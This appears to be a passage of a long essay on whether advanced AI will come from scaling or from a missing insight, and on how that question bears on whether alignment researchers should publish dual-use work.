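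This can make algorithmic progress appear where nobody has invented anything. If developers adopt one good design and then only enlarge it, the design looks better every year compared with an LSTM of the same size, because its advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each word, grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs. It doesn't grow at all relative to ordinary transformers, because mixture-of-experts transformers have a constant twofold advantage over them.

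The largest LSTM in these experiments had about 20 million parameters, and Epoch AI criticizes the extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. A small error in the slope could change the 352-fold figure a lot. The two large changes still account for most of the gains when the researchers vary the difference between the slopes by 25%, so the general finding is more reliable than the exact numbers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the finding is too cautious. Other experiments found that the mixture-of-experts gain was 7-fold or 20-fold and that it also grows with scale.

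Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who focuses on how the brain learns, relies on these results in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026). Apart from the transformer and the 2022 correction, he thinks changes to the core learning algorithm have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Much of the other work fits software to particular chips, and those gains are limited because a processor can't be more than 100% busy. He treats RLHF and reasoning separately, as important changes that efficiency doesn't capture. Some readers disagree with this separation because a small model with reasoning training can match a larger one without it.

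As a check, he considers nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat cost $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. He suggests the fall might break down into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the software to the chips and 8 from better training text. These are guesses he chose to fit the total, and he says he is not remotely an expert.

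Better evidence on training text came in September 2026. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The newer text improved efficiency 12-fold and the newer recipes 3.7-fold. Millidge (2025) had already argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the progress came from data, though he also saw signs that algorithms were beginning to contribute more.

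The experiment probably undervalues ideas. Small models benefit most from carefully chosen text because they have no capacity to spare for low-quality text. Many recipe changes keep very large training runs from failing rather than saving computation, and that benefit wouldn't show up in a small run. Patel and Han make both points themselves.

So the history contains a few large ideas, a huge increase in computing, and a lot of work on data. That leaves more room for the insight pathway than a steady stream of inventions would, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may depend on fundamentally new architectures. But their results count against the expectation that the decisive idea will come from a theorist with one computer, because the transformer's advantage was modest at small scale. The advantage of such an idea may not be obvious until somebody spends a lot of money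 on it. Forethought points out that if the transformer had not yet been invented, even a badly built one would easily beat an LSTM at the scale of 2026.

DeepSeek-V3 is an example of how ideas and scale combine. Its Chinese developer had limited access to advanced chips. The final training run used 2.8 million processor-hours, while Meta used about 31 million hours on more powerful processors to train Llama 3.1-405B. New ideas made up for much of the shortage, but Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that DeepSeek's most effective innovations work best at scale.

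### Byrnes's case for an undiscovered core

All these measurements concern language models and their predecessors. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm and will never become AGI, whatever developers add to them. He expects someone to find a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that works quite differently.

His evidence is the human brain. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he thinks it runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout. The instructions for building the brain must fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet people with this same brain design invented farming, science and computers, none of which it evolved for. Nobody knows how the cortex works. Anyone with a complete theory of it could write a program that does what people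 do, and no such program exists, so he concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

He guesses that training a system of human ability from scratch might need only one gaming graphics card, and that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, the figure is in the millions. He reasons that language models became useful early by imitating human text, while a brain-like system would have to develop human-level understanding by itself, so most of the research would be done by the time it could do anything that language models can't. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could build superintelligence once the method became known, so publishing the key idea would be extremely dangerous.

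This algorithm could exist undiscovered, even with so much money at stake. Byrnes answers the objection that somebody would have found it already by saying that some simple ideas take a long time. People put wheels on suitcases surprisingly late, and nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, despite a million-dollar prize.

Critics in the comments on his argument mostly accept that a different paradigm is possible, but they dispute that it would arrive suddenly. They say that somebody will have a worse version, needing perhaps a thousand times as much computing, before anyone has the complete algorithm. They expect companies with large data centres to run that version first and combine it with language models, so it joins the existing trend. One critic expects a large cluster to be automating much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence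 on a gaming card.

The critics also doubt that an algorithm with a simple core would take little work to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but getting from there to present systems took years. They add that evolution works by small steps, so the parts of the brain's algorithm were probably useful one at a time, and engineers could adopt them the same way. A defender of Byrnes replies that the steam engine also developed gradually, but someone who copies a finished one piece by piece may find that it does nothing until the last piece is in place. Byrnes thinks AI developers already use the parts of the brain's method that would help a language model, but lack the part that the cortex performs.

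The brain shows that another route to general intelligence exists, but not that AI has to take it, since aeroplanes fly without flapping. We also can't infer from it how much work separates a first impressive demonstration from superintelligence, which is what Byrnes and his critics mainly disagree about. Byrnes draws some support from the history of language models, which suggests that people get close to the best available efficiency quite soon after settling on a method. But he doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence, and the growing advantage of transformers at scale supports his critics' view that large clusters will reach superintelligence first.

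### How long would a new paradigm take?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) thinks the need for a new paradigm doesn't imply that advanced AI will arrive late, although people often assume it does. He discusses two well-known sceptics. On his account, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but won't be a language model, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects deep learning combined with something else. Both would therefore keep part of the present method, and the missing idea may be no bigger than ones the field has already had.

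Alexander estimates the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted n years will probably last about n more. If the last advance came n years ago, the chance of waiting longer than t more years is n/(n + t). The transformer appeared nine years before he wrote, so the chance of an equally large advance is 50% within nine years and 25% within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance is 50% within 16 years and 25% within about five. He expects the true wait to be shorter, because far more people now work on AI and AI itself will increasingly help them. The new method also wouldn't need years of scaling up, since the data centres already exist.

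The calculation is a sensible warning against complacency but a crude forecast. Its result depends on which past discoveries count as equally large, and the wait would be longer if AGI needed two new ideas instead of one. Byrnes has a much more radical view of what is missing, but his guess of 5 to 25 years overlaps with Alexander's range.

Alexander and Byrnes disagree more about what happens next. Alexander thinks companies will keep enlarging language models while that works. When that stops working, he expects them to try proposals they already have, and progress to resume from about the same point at about the same rate. Byrnes expects the new method to look useless until shortly before it overtakes everything else.

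### If scaled-up AI finds the missing idea

One pathway can also lead to the other. Language models might never become advanced AI themselves but still become good enough at research to discover the algorithm that leads to it. A commenter on *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* made the related point in 2023 that AI no smarter than people could still take over all human research, particularly if it ran faster and cost less.

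Byrnes doubts this. In *Foom & Doom 1* he expects language models to help the way search engines and programming tools do, with people still having the important ideas. He adds that he doesn't much care about the question, because he worries about what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it. The question matters more to someone deciding whether to publish a theory, because AIs doing research might soon find the same theory anyway.

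Whether AI research could speed itself up in this way depends partly on its returns, which are roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If that number is above 1, each improvement in AI produces a larger one and progress accelerates, but if it is below 1, the process fades. According to Epoch AI, published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Many assume that efficiency improves only threefold a year, so the estimates would rise if the true rate were higher. But if most past gains came from scaling up a few good designs, AI researchers without extra computing power would make much slower progress than the historical rate suggests.

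Scale-dependence could also favour acceleration. Forethought suggests that each increase in computing brings a new set of useful algorithms within reach, so AI researchers who start with much larger data centres than today's might find many that they could not have predicted from past experience. The data results are ambiguous too. An automated researcher could be good at choosing better text, because it can train a model on each version and see which scores higher. But most of the improvements that Patel and Han measured came from selecting within the same stock of web pages, which researchers can do only a limited number of times.

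Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the harder case, in which AI needs millions of recorded examples of each job before it can do that job. Collecting those examples could take years or decades. It concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but probably not stop it from accelerating.

All these estimates come from a period when people did the research, so they are weak evidence about whether an AI system can have an idea that replaces its own design. Such an idea is harder to test than a change in training text. A researcher who gives the scaling pathway 50% therefore still has to divide the other 50% between people finding the missing idea and AI systems finding it. If she thinks these are equally likely, her estimate of the chance that advanced AI requires a human insight is 25%.

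## What does each pathway imply for publishing?

If advanced AI comes from scaling up existing methods, publishing a typical safety result probably brings it forward by days or weeks. If it needs a missing idea, most safety results won't bring it forward at all, but a theoretical one might bring it forward by years. MIRI worked mainly on theory in 2018, so it had to deal with this difference early.

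### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Nate Soares (2018), who signed MIRI's update that year, used the two comparisons introduced earlier to explain the problem. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so rounding errors can build up over a long calculation. Interval arithmetic instead keeps a lower and an upper bound on the true answer at every step. To three decimal places, it gives 1.414 and 1.415 as the bounds on the square root of 2. Discovering interval arithmetic provides a new way to do arithmetic but doesn't make neural networks any cheaper to train.

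A theory of alignment might help developers control what a system aims at without giving them a new way to build a powerful one. In that case, Soares thought MIRI should spread the theory as widely as possible, so that people working on capabilities would adopt it.

Probability theory is different because nobody in 1800 could have said which part of it would one day help a network recognise a cat. A programmer can build such a network without thinking much about probability, but the people who discovered machine learning thought about it a great deal, and researchers still use it to understand their algorithms. If a theory of alignment turned out to have similarly unforeseeable uses, Soares thought it much less clear that spreading it would do good. He concluded that MIRI should be cautious about releasing results and might have to delay some for a very long time, because finding out where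 an insight leads is slow.

Soares thought this worry mattered less if deep learning was already close to AGI. Developers would have a method that worked, and nobody would have much time to turn an abstract theory into a different method. Most of the theory's effect would come from applying it directly to deep-learning systems. He also thought that people could reach AGI by trial and error without understanding intelligence, as evolution did. They might still need a theory to control what the resulting system aimed at.

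But MIRI's staff disagreed about when AGI would arrive, and Soares didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI arrived soon. That's a sensible attitude to the risk of publishing, but delay is risky too. If existing methods are close to advanced AI, a theory that MIRI holds back for five years may come out after developers have built the systems it was meant for.

The harm from delaying publication depends on how finished the theory is. Soares compared MIRI's early work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who recorded his many discoveries about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. Most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce them to a few equations. Withholding work at the notebook stage does little harm on either pathway, but withholding a finished theory could do a lot, particularly on the scaling pathway, where developers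 could already be using it.

### How many days is an efficiency gain worth?

Suppose a safety researcher finds a training method that makes models easier to monitor and also happens to make training 5% more efficient. Estimates discussed earlier suggest that training efficiency grows about three- to sixfold a year. If it grows by a factor of g each year, the field would gain 5% anyway in ln 1.05 / ln g years, which is about 16 days at threefold growth and 10 days at sixfold growth.

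A fixed gain equals fewer days of progress when the field moves faster. At the 20-fold annual improvement that MIRI's Technical Governance Team expected, a 5% gain equals 6 days of progress.

The calculation assumes that every leading developer adopts the method at once and that the 5% gain comes on top of their other improvements. A developer that has already fixed the same inefficiency in another way gains nothing, so the true figure is probably lower. The calculation also assumes that the gain is the same at every scale. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that this is true of most improvements but not of the most important ones. If the monitoring method's advantage grew with scale, the gain could be 5% in a small experiment and much larger in a very large training run.

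The number of days also depends on how progress is measured. Computing budgets grow too, by about fourfold a year, so computing power multiplied by efficiency grows 12- to 24-fold a year. If the arrival of advanced AI depends on that product, a 5% gain brings it forward by only 6 or 7 days.

However, Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes efficiency growth of only about 30% a year to the core learning algorithm. At that rate, researchers would take 68 days to make the algorithm another 5% more efficient. But Epoch AI counts both better data and better algorithms as software progress, and developers can make up for a missing algorithmic improvement by choosing better text. Estimates of when advanced AI will arrive should therefore use the overall rate of software progress.

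Publishing does even less harm if somebody else would soon find the same method. Suppose a company would have found it six months later. Publishing puts the field 10 to 16 days ahead for those six months, and then the field is back where it would have been. Advanced AI arrives sooner only if it arrives during those months, or if developers use the head start to earn money or make discoveries that have a lasting effect.

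Twenty independent gains of 5% together multiply efficiency by about 2.65, which is worth seven to eleven months of progress at the same rates. A few training methods may also be worth far more than 5% each. If reasoning training counts as an efficiency gain, as a commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* argues, the tenfold estimate mentioned earlier makes it worth 15 to 25 months of ordinary efficiency progress. A safety researcher who found a gain that large could not dismiss its effect as a matter of days.

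She also can't assume that her work will get lost among all the capabilities research. In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, Steiner puts the ratio of AI workers to alignment researchers at about 1,000 to 1. But he counted only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning at ICML 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, so one good paper is a noticeable share of that subject. Alignment researchers also choose problems that matter for very powerful AI, while most other papers concern present-day applications. He guesses that this reduces the effective crowd to about ten.

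This is a good argument against assuming the effect is zero, but it doesn't show that withholding would achieve much. Forethought considers the importance of scale in past improvements moderate evidence that limiting progress in algorithms won't work without also limiting computing power, which a small safety group can't do. On the scaling pathway, such a group should therefore publish most of what it finds and be cautious only about results that would make training much cheaper.

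### Why one idea could matter far more

The conversion into days assumes that other researchers will make the same progress at a steady rate. This assumption fails if advanced AI needs an idea that nobody else is close to finding. Publishing the idea then brings advanced AI forward by however long others would have taken to find it. If that is ten years, publishing work with a 1% chance of containing such an idea would bring advanced AI forward by about 37 days on average, although there is a 99% chance that it would have no effect.

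The final steps could also be very quick. Byrnes guesses that getting from the first clearly relevant results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years. For a team of 15, that is two years at most, which is also his upper estimate in calendar time. At the low end, a single training run could produce both the first impressive system and superintelligence. These estimates, and his expectation that tens of thousands of groups could use the method once it was known, rest on his views about how the brain works. Most people in AI safety expect something more gradual.

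Many groups could be capable even if he is wrong that a gaming card is enough. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that a training run with roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime costs about $200,000, falling to about $30,000 five years later. Many universities could afford that. Another commenter doubts that one or two graphics cards could imitate a brain, because they can't reproduce its huge number of long-distance connections.

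Byrnes's estimates create a dilemma for anyone who discovers the method. If it becomes known, many groups will start building this kind of AI at once, and the jump to superintelligence will be even sharper. Nobody will have time for much safety work, and governments won't be able to slow the groups down by watching large data centres. If the discoverers keep quiet, outsiders can't evaluate the risk, most alignment researchers can't work on the problem, and the rest of society can't prepare. Byrnes thinks developers could slow down deliberately only if one group was far ahead, kept its algorithms very secret and used its lead for testing. He expects this to gain months at best.

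I think the dilemma is less severe before anyone has the method. Researchers can study what goals a brain-like AI might have without publishing how it learns, and Byrnes works on the safety of such systems by studying brains. Researchers may not be able to keep the two topics separate for long, because a full account of the AI's goals could require details of the learning algorithm. The dilemma also depends on the final steps being short. If Byrnes's critics are right that a worse and more expensive version will come first, researchers could spend years testing it in public, and the choice would be more like the one on the scaling pathway.

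A new idea may also be hard to recognise as dangerous. One part of the missing algorithm might not improve any existing system on its own, so a researcher can't judge its danger by checking whether it raises a language model's scores. The way researchers describe their work doesn't help much either. Byrnes says nearly everyone he can think of who is trying to replace language models with something more powerful describes the work in terms that suggest safety, such as "controllability" or "robustness", and he thinks most of them are sincere.

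How long others would take to make the same discovery depends on whether they know there is a problem to solve. Commenters on *The problem with infohazards as a concept* compare two discoveries at Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research laboratory. The inventors of the transistor worried that another laboratory would invent it first, because several groups were working on the same known problem. Claude Shannon's theory of information surprised almost everybody. He showed that one measure, the bit, applies to every kind of message and channel. Engineers had assumed that different messages needed different equipment, so they saw no problem to solve.

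A sceptic in the same discussion replies that Shannon was among the first people to need the theory, since digital computers were only just arriving, and that someone else would soon have found practical ways to correct transmission errors. The defender answers that Richard Hamming, who invented the first efficient error-correcting code, shared an office with Shannon. We can't tell from either argument how much later the theory would have come without Shannon. The comparison is still useful, because other researchers are probably close to a result that solves a famous problem, but may not be close to one that reveals a new problem.

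Some people in that discussion think theory matters less than applying it. Deep learning succeeded largely because people added computing power and data, and its theory still lags behind. If advanced AI develops the same way, even the right idea would need years of engineering after publication, but publishing it would still allow that engineering to begin.

### Five kinds of result

The ratings below are rough judgements about a typical result of each kind, because nobody has measured these effects. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* recommends using the ratio of acceleration to safety benefit, which can change a lot depending on which pathway is right.

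| Result | Safety benefit if scaling is enough | Acceleration if scaling is enough | Safety benefit if a new idea is needed | Acceleration if a new idea is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational theory | Low to moderate | Low | High | Usually low, possibly very high |
| Interpretability finding | High | Low to moderate | Low | Usually low, occasionally high |
| Training method | High | Moderate, sometimes high | Low to moderate | Low |
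| Capability evaluation | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Description of what current systems lack | Moderate | Low | Moderate | High if specific and credible |

**Foundational theory** is more useful for safety if a new idea is needed, because nobody can yet run experiments on the systems the theory must cover. If scaling is enough, developers can use only the parts that apply to existing networks, and they may have little time to work out how. The risk of acceleration is also higher if a new idea is needed, because the theory could contain that idea or lead someone to it. That risk is still low in most cases, because most theories will resemble interval arithmetic or be wrong.

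Interpretability researchers study the systems we already have. If those systems grow into advanced AI, a way to detect deception in them is very valuable, but if a different kind of AI replaces them, many of the findings won't carry over. Induction heads, for example, are part of an attention mechanism, which the new system may not have. An interpretability finding could occasionally speed up AI more if advanced AI requires a new idea, because an explanation of how networks learn might suggest a better learning method. Induction heads helped inspire new architectures, but these are more efficient versions of existing methods, so they're weak evidence that interpretability could lead to a new paradigm.

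A new training method loses much of its safety value if advanced AI needs a new idea. Developers could use RLHF right away because they already had a language model that had learned from human text. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to learn without imitating human text, so developers might not have a similar starting point. Learning a reward from people's choices could still be useful, so the rating doesn't fall to low.

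If advanced AI needs a new idea, a training method also accelerates it less, since a better chatbot doesn't supply that idea. But if scaling is enough, the method improves the systems that will become advanced AI and makes larger ones more profitable to build. Steiner is somewhat reassured that people mostly want to use RLHF for its original purpose, getting complicated human preferences into an AI. He worries more about alignment work that unlocks entirely new capabilities than about work that makes existing products 5% better. The difference in acceleration between the two pathways would shrink if language models became good enough at research to find the new idea themselves, because any improvement to them would then bring the discovery closer.

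Capability evaluations are valuable on the scaling pathway because they measure the systems that will become dangerous, while governments and developers can still act on the results. They would give much less warning of a new kind of AI. Byrnes expects it to keep learning, so it could fail a test and work out the answer later. He also expects few people to use it before it becomes superintelligent, so evaluators would have little to measure. The acceleration rating stays the same, since leading developers mostly know what their own models can do. A test can still help people improve the skill it measures, and *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* describes a project that aims to both measure and improve conceptual reasoning.

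For a short piece of writing, acceleration differs most between the two pathways in the last row, which covers describing a weakness of current AI. If scaling is enough, companies already know their models' main weaknesses and have large teams working on them, so describing one changes little. If a new idea is needed, a good description could lead many groups to work on a problem nobody had noticed. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes a remark that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a huge AI-assisted effort to solve it. The remark is about open research problems in general, but a convincing account of what AI lacks could attract similar attention. The safety benefit is moderate on both pathways because the description helps safety researchers prepare for systems that no longer have the weakness.

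The risk of describing a missing ingredient for AI depends largely on who describes it and how specifically. People propose such ingredients all the time, and hardly anyone acts on them. Others are much more likely to act on one that a respected researcher presents at a major conference with working code. Some forum writers object to keeping these ideas secret because nobody can then check them, and because the leading companies are probably working on them anyway. That's often true, but an idea that takes few resources to use is more dangerous when everyone has it than when a few companies do. A researcher might safely write that language models need far more text than a child hears, which everyone in the field knows, but hesitate to explain how the child manages with less.

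## Can a researcher take both pathways seriously at once?

A researcher can take both pathways seriously as long as she uses the same probabilities to argue that AI is urgent and to decide what to keep secret. It is easy to use different ones by mistake, and people who warn about AI while withholding their own ideas can sound as if they have.

### The charge of inconsistency

Suppose a researcher tells a funder that little time remains because AI companies already have methods that work and only need larger data centres. The next day she refuses to publish a theory of learning because it might contain an idea those companies lack. Her two reasons conflict. If larger data centres are enough, the companies don't need her theory, and if they do need a new idea, she has lost her reason for telling the funder that time is short.

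Both premises also suit the researcher. One makes her work important and the other excuses her from showing it to anyone, so she can ask for urgent funding for research that no outsider can check, as could someone with no useful ideas.

Part of the apparent inconsistency comes from treating a community as one person. If half the alignment researchers on a forum expect scaling to be enough and the other half think a new idea will be needed, the forum will be full of both arguments even if nobody believes both. But some people do hold both views, and this explanation doesn't apply to them.

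### A forum argument from 2025

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a mid-2025 forum post by Valentine, proposes that people who fear AI should reconsider their focus on doom if the situation still feels much the same in January 2028. Valentine is the pen name of Michael Smith, who cofounded the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills.

Random Developer, a commenter who evaluates language models professionally, replied that these models alone won't quite become AGI, but that a single clever insight would close at least half the remaining distance. The commenter argued that once somebody published the insight, many organisations could train such systems in secret, and a weak AGI might run on a 2028 desktop computer. Random Developer had a few candidates for the insight but refused to describe them.

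This position is consistent because the insight pathway is the reason for both the urgency and the secrecy. Somebody may already have had the idea, or it may take years, and publishing a good candidate would shorten the wait.

Valentine was unimpressed because he had joined the community in 2011, and people had feared being one clever idea away from AGI for as long as he could remember. He couldn't tell whether he was hearing an honest report of a good argument or an idea that spreads because it is frightening, so he thought "Well, maybe" and mostly ignored it. Another commenter pointed out that the transformer had arrived in the meantime. Somebody who thought AGI was two insights away in 2010 and one away in 2025 could have been right both times.

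Another reader objected to secrecy because nobody can check a hidden idea and leading companies are working on it anyway. Random Developer was less worried about a couple of companies reaching AGI than about the whole internet reaching it with a freely available model. In a further reply, the companies were the greater concern because they have the computing power and the incentive to push capabilities forward, while forum readers are more likely to use an idea to study alignment in weak open models.

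Another commenter explicitly combined the two pathways. They expected transformers to keep gaining capabilities with scale and accepted the "bitter lesson", AI researcher Richard Sutton's name for the observation that methods that make good use of more computing tend to win. They also claimed that some optimizations would help intelligent models at any scale. They thought it would be dangerous to publicise the details widely "in case we happen to be in the world of a hardware overhang", where a cluster smaller than a data centre could already support AGI or a self-improving AI.

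That comment is also consistent. It predicts that scale will keep adding capabilities, which is a weaker claim than that scale will be enough, and it treats the overhang only as a possibility to guard against.

### Four claims about insight

The charge of inconsistency is persuasive partly because "we need a new insight" can mean several things.

| Claim | What it says | Compatible with A? |
|---|---|---|
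| A | Scaling existing methods is enough to reach advanced AI | |
| B | Advanced AI can't arrive without a new insight | No |
| C | A new insight would bring advanced AI sooner or make it cheaper | Yes |
| D | Making advanced AI safe requires a new insight | Yes |

A and B can't both be true, because B denies that existing methods are enough, but a researcher who is unsure which is true can give each some probability. A, C and D can all be true. Similarly, sailing ships were enough to cross the Atlantic, but steam engines made the crossing faster, and sailors needed accurate clocks to work out their longitude and cross more safely.

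MIRI's 2018 update is often about D where a hurried reader might see B. In it, Nate Soares argued that developers need coherent concepts of optimization and of aiming a system at a goal in order to control AGI. He thought developers could still reach AGI without them, by making one small improvement after another. Evolution selected for having descendants, but it produced people who enjoy ice cream and invented birth control. Soares worried that developers would similarly train a powerful system and find that its goals differed from the ones they had trained it for.

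D explains why someone who expects scaling to succeed might still spend a career on theory, but it doesn't justify keeping the theory secret. A researcher who accepts A and D but rejects C should publish, because developers will need her theory and it won't help them reach advanced AI any sooner. So for a researcher who thinks scaling is probably enough, much of the case for secrecy depends on C.

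There is some reason to believe C even if A is true. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares a modern data centre, which uses as much electricity as a small city, with a person, who uses about as much as a large light bulb. So AI could probably become much more efficient, whether or not companies could succeed without that improvement.

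But the comparison doesn't show that anyone is close to finding that efficiency, or that one idea would provide it. A commenter on *Taboo “compute overhang”* defines the worrying case more narrowly, as one or a few easy-to-find insights away from building AGI with much less computing power than the largest training runs so far have used. The commenter thinks this possibility is strategically important but admits that the definition is fuzzy. The hardest part to estimate is how easily someone could find those insights.

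### Putting numbers on both pathways

Suppose a researcher gives A a probability of 70% and B a probability of 30%. This ignores the possibility that advanced AI is out of reach either way. If B is true, the necessary insight would certainly speed things up, because advanced AI can't arrive without it. If A is true, she thinks there is a 40% chance that some new insight would make advanced AI arrive sooner or cost less. The overall chance that an insight would speed things up is

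0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.58, or 58%.

So she can believe both that scaling will probably be enough and that an insight would probably speed things up. Almost half of the 58% (28 percentage points) comes from cases where scaling is enough.

She is least sure of the 40%. If she lowered it to 10%, the total would fall to 37%, and if she raised it to 80%, the total would rise to 86%. Two people with the same view of scaling could therefore disagree a lot about secrecy.

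The size of the speed-up also differs between the two pathways. If larger data centres would produce advanced AI in six years anyway, no insight can bring it forward by more than six years, though one could still let many more groups build it. If B is true, the speed-up could be decades. But if advanced AI needs two new ideas, publishing one may not change the date until somebody finds the other.

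### When the two arguments really do conflict

The researcher should use the same probabilities to judge urgency. Suppose she thinks advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving within five years if scaling is enough. If scaling isn't enough, she uses 25%, which is roughly what *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives for an advance as large as deep learning. Her overall estimate of the chance that advanced AI arrives within five years is 0.70 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.25, or 42.5%.

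| What she assumes | Advanced AI within five years | An insight would speed it up |
|---|---|---|
| A is certain | 50% | 40% |
| B is certain | 25% | 100% |
| A is 70% likely, B is 30% likely | 42.5% | 58% |

She is inconsistent if she tells the funder 50% and tells her colleagues that an insight would certainly speed things up. No single probability for A gives her both, because the first claim requires A to be certain and the second requires B to be certain. A critic can test for this by asking how likely she thinks scaling is to be enough and checking whether she uses the same answer in both arguments.

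In this example, the mistake exaggerates urgency by only 7.5 percentage points but the case for secrecy by 42. Advanced AI could arrive fairly soon on either pathway, so admitting that she doesn't know which is right weakens the argument for urgency only slightly.

Some people never based their urgency on scaling. *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a 2021 chat transcript, opens with a quotation from Soares, who puts the chance of AGI by 2070 at around 85%. One of his reasons is that the gap between AI in 1970 and AI when he made the estimate was plausibly larger than the gap that remained. He extrapolates from the general pace of progress, whatever produced it. His argument may be wrong, since nobody can measure the remaining gap, but it doesn't conflict with MIRI's worry about publishing theory.

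People can also be inconsistent without noticing. A participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* describes having a median estimate for superintelligence that was decades away after talking with some colleagues and less than ten years away after talking with others. Plenty of people are probably like this and don't admit it. They could then base a funding application on one estimate and a publication policy on the other. It would be better to settle on one set of probabilities first and use it for both.

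### Can the evidence ever favour publishing?

Someone could still object that a researcher who takes both pathways seriously has an excuse to stay silent whatever happens. If AI advances quickly, she can say the situation is too dangerous for openness, and if it stalls, she can say the missing idea has become more valuable.

If she becomes more secretive with every piece of news, good or bad for scaling, she isn't following her own estimates. Evidence that scaling is enough should make her more worried about time and less worried about publishing theory. If her probability for A rose from 70% to 90%, the chance that an insight would speed things up would fall from 58% to 46%.

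The objection is still partly right. However strong the evidence for scaling becomes, the total can't fall below 40% unless she also changes her estimate of C. She therefore has to say what would change that estimate, or part of her case for secrecy can't be tested against evidence.

A reader of *Consider chilling out in 2028* similarly asked Random Developer for a date by which the single-breakthrough theory would be proven false. Random Developer had already written down very specific predictions and stored them somewhere safe, but thought 2028 would be a terrible year to revise them, because a future in which AI causes disaster and one in which it fizzles out would look much the same for the next few years. That could well be true, but someone with an unfalsifiable theory would give the same answer.

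Private predictions help keep their author honest but don't help anyone else. Random Developer could have published a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code computed from its contents. The code reveals practically nothing about the predictions, but it would let readers confirm later that nobody had altered them. It wouldn't let anyone find a flaw in the reasoning now, so the researcher still has to show the idea to at least one capable critic who doesn't already agree with her.

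### Whose insight is it?

The 58% in the example is the chance that some insight would speed up AI, not the chance that this researcher has found it. If she thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that her paper contains such an insight, assuming one exists, the chance that the paper will speed up AI in this way is about one in 1,700.

Researchers could easily overrate their own chances. If 200 theorists each think they have a 10% chance of being the first to find the same missing idea, their estimates add up to 20 first discoverers, but there can only be one. Most of them must be overconfident, even if each has an argument that seems reasonable to them.

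Random Developer's estimates show how quickly such views can change. A year earlier, the commenter had vaguely guessed that AGI was four or five breakthroughs away. Reasoning models supplied one, and by 2025 Random Developer thought only about one more was needed, followed by smaller changes. The commenter based the new estimate on a year of experiments, benchmarks and reading, which is a good reason to revise a guess. Random Developer still expected to be wrong about the details of the proposed breakthrough and had not tested it, believing that getting closer to AGI would be bad.

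MIRI appears to have had at least one false alarm. Anna Salamon, a member of its board, recalled in the 2018 update that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved, and it involved no practical engineering. In the same update, Soares observed that machine-learning researchers weren't widely using it. He also acknowledged that some of MIRI's worries about its insights had turned out to be "paranoid or silly upon reflection".

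A researcher should keep a record of how often she has expected an idea to be dangerous and what came of it. One harmless theory doesn't prove that the next will be harmless, and an insight's effects may take years to appear. But if ten of her predictions have come to nothing after ten years, she should be much less confident in the eleventh. She should also find out how many other groups are working on the same problem, since that affects both her chance of being first and how much she would achieve by staying silent.

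### What should change the estimates?

One commenter on Valentine's post gave an unusually clear example of how to update. The commenter was about 80% confident that language models with reinforcement learning would scale to superintelligence, and would drop to about 70% if no AI had written a groundbreaking scientific paper by 2027. Those figures are consistent with thinking such a paper is 50% likely by then if scaling is enough and 14% likely if it isn't. Under the same assumptions, seeing the paper should raise the commenter's confidence to about 93%. People who say what would lower their confidence should also say what would raise it, and by how much.

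The next few years should provide other evidence about A. In the LessWrong discussion of *Consider chilling out in 2028*, one commenter expects the money for rapid growth in training systems to run out between 2027 and 2029 if AGI hasn't arrived, with the effect on models visible a year or so later. Another expects growth in computing to slow substantially by around 2030. Algorithmic progress would then slow too, since most of it depends on more computing. An early sign would be that nobody is willing in 2027 or 2028 to start building five-gigawatt training systems.

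How much we learn from a slowdown depends on its cause. If companies build a much larger system and the resulting model is hardly better, that is strong evidence against A. If they never build it because investors lose patience, advanced AI will probably take longer, but we'd learn much less about whether existing methods would have been enough.

Researchers can also watch whether models become able to learn from experience during use by changing their weights instead of just keeping notes. The commenter who expects the money to run out thinks that if everyone is working on this and it still hasn't appeared by 2028, it may take much longer. Such a delay would favour B if advanced AI requires this kind of learning. If developers easily add it to existing models, that would favour A.

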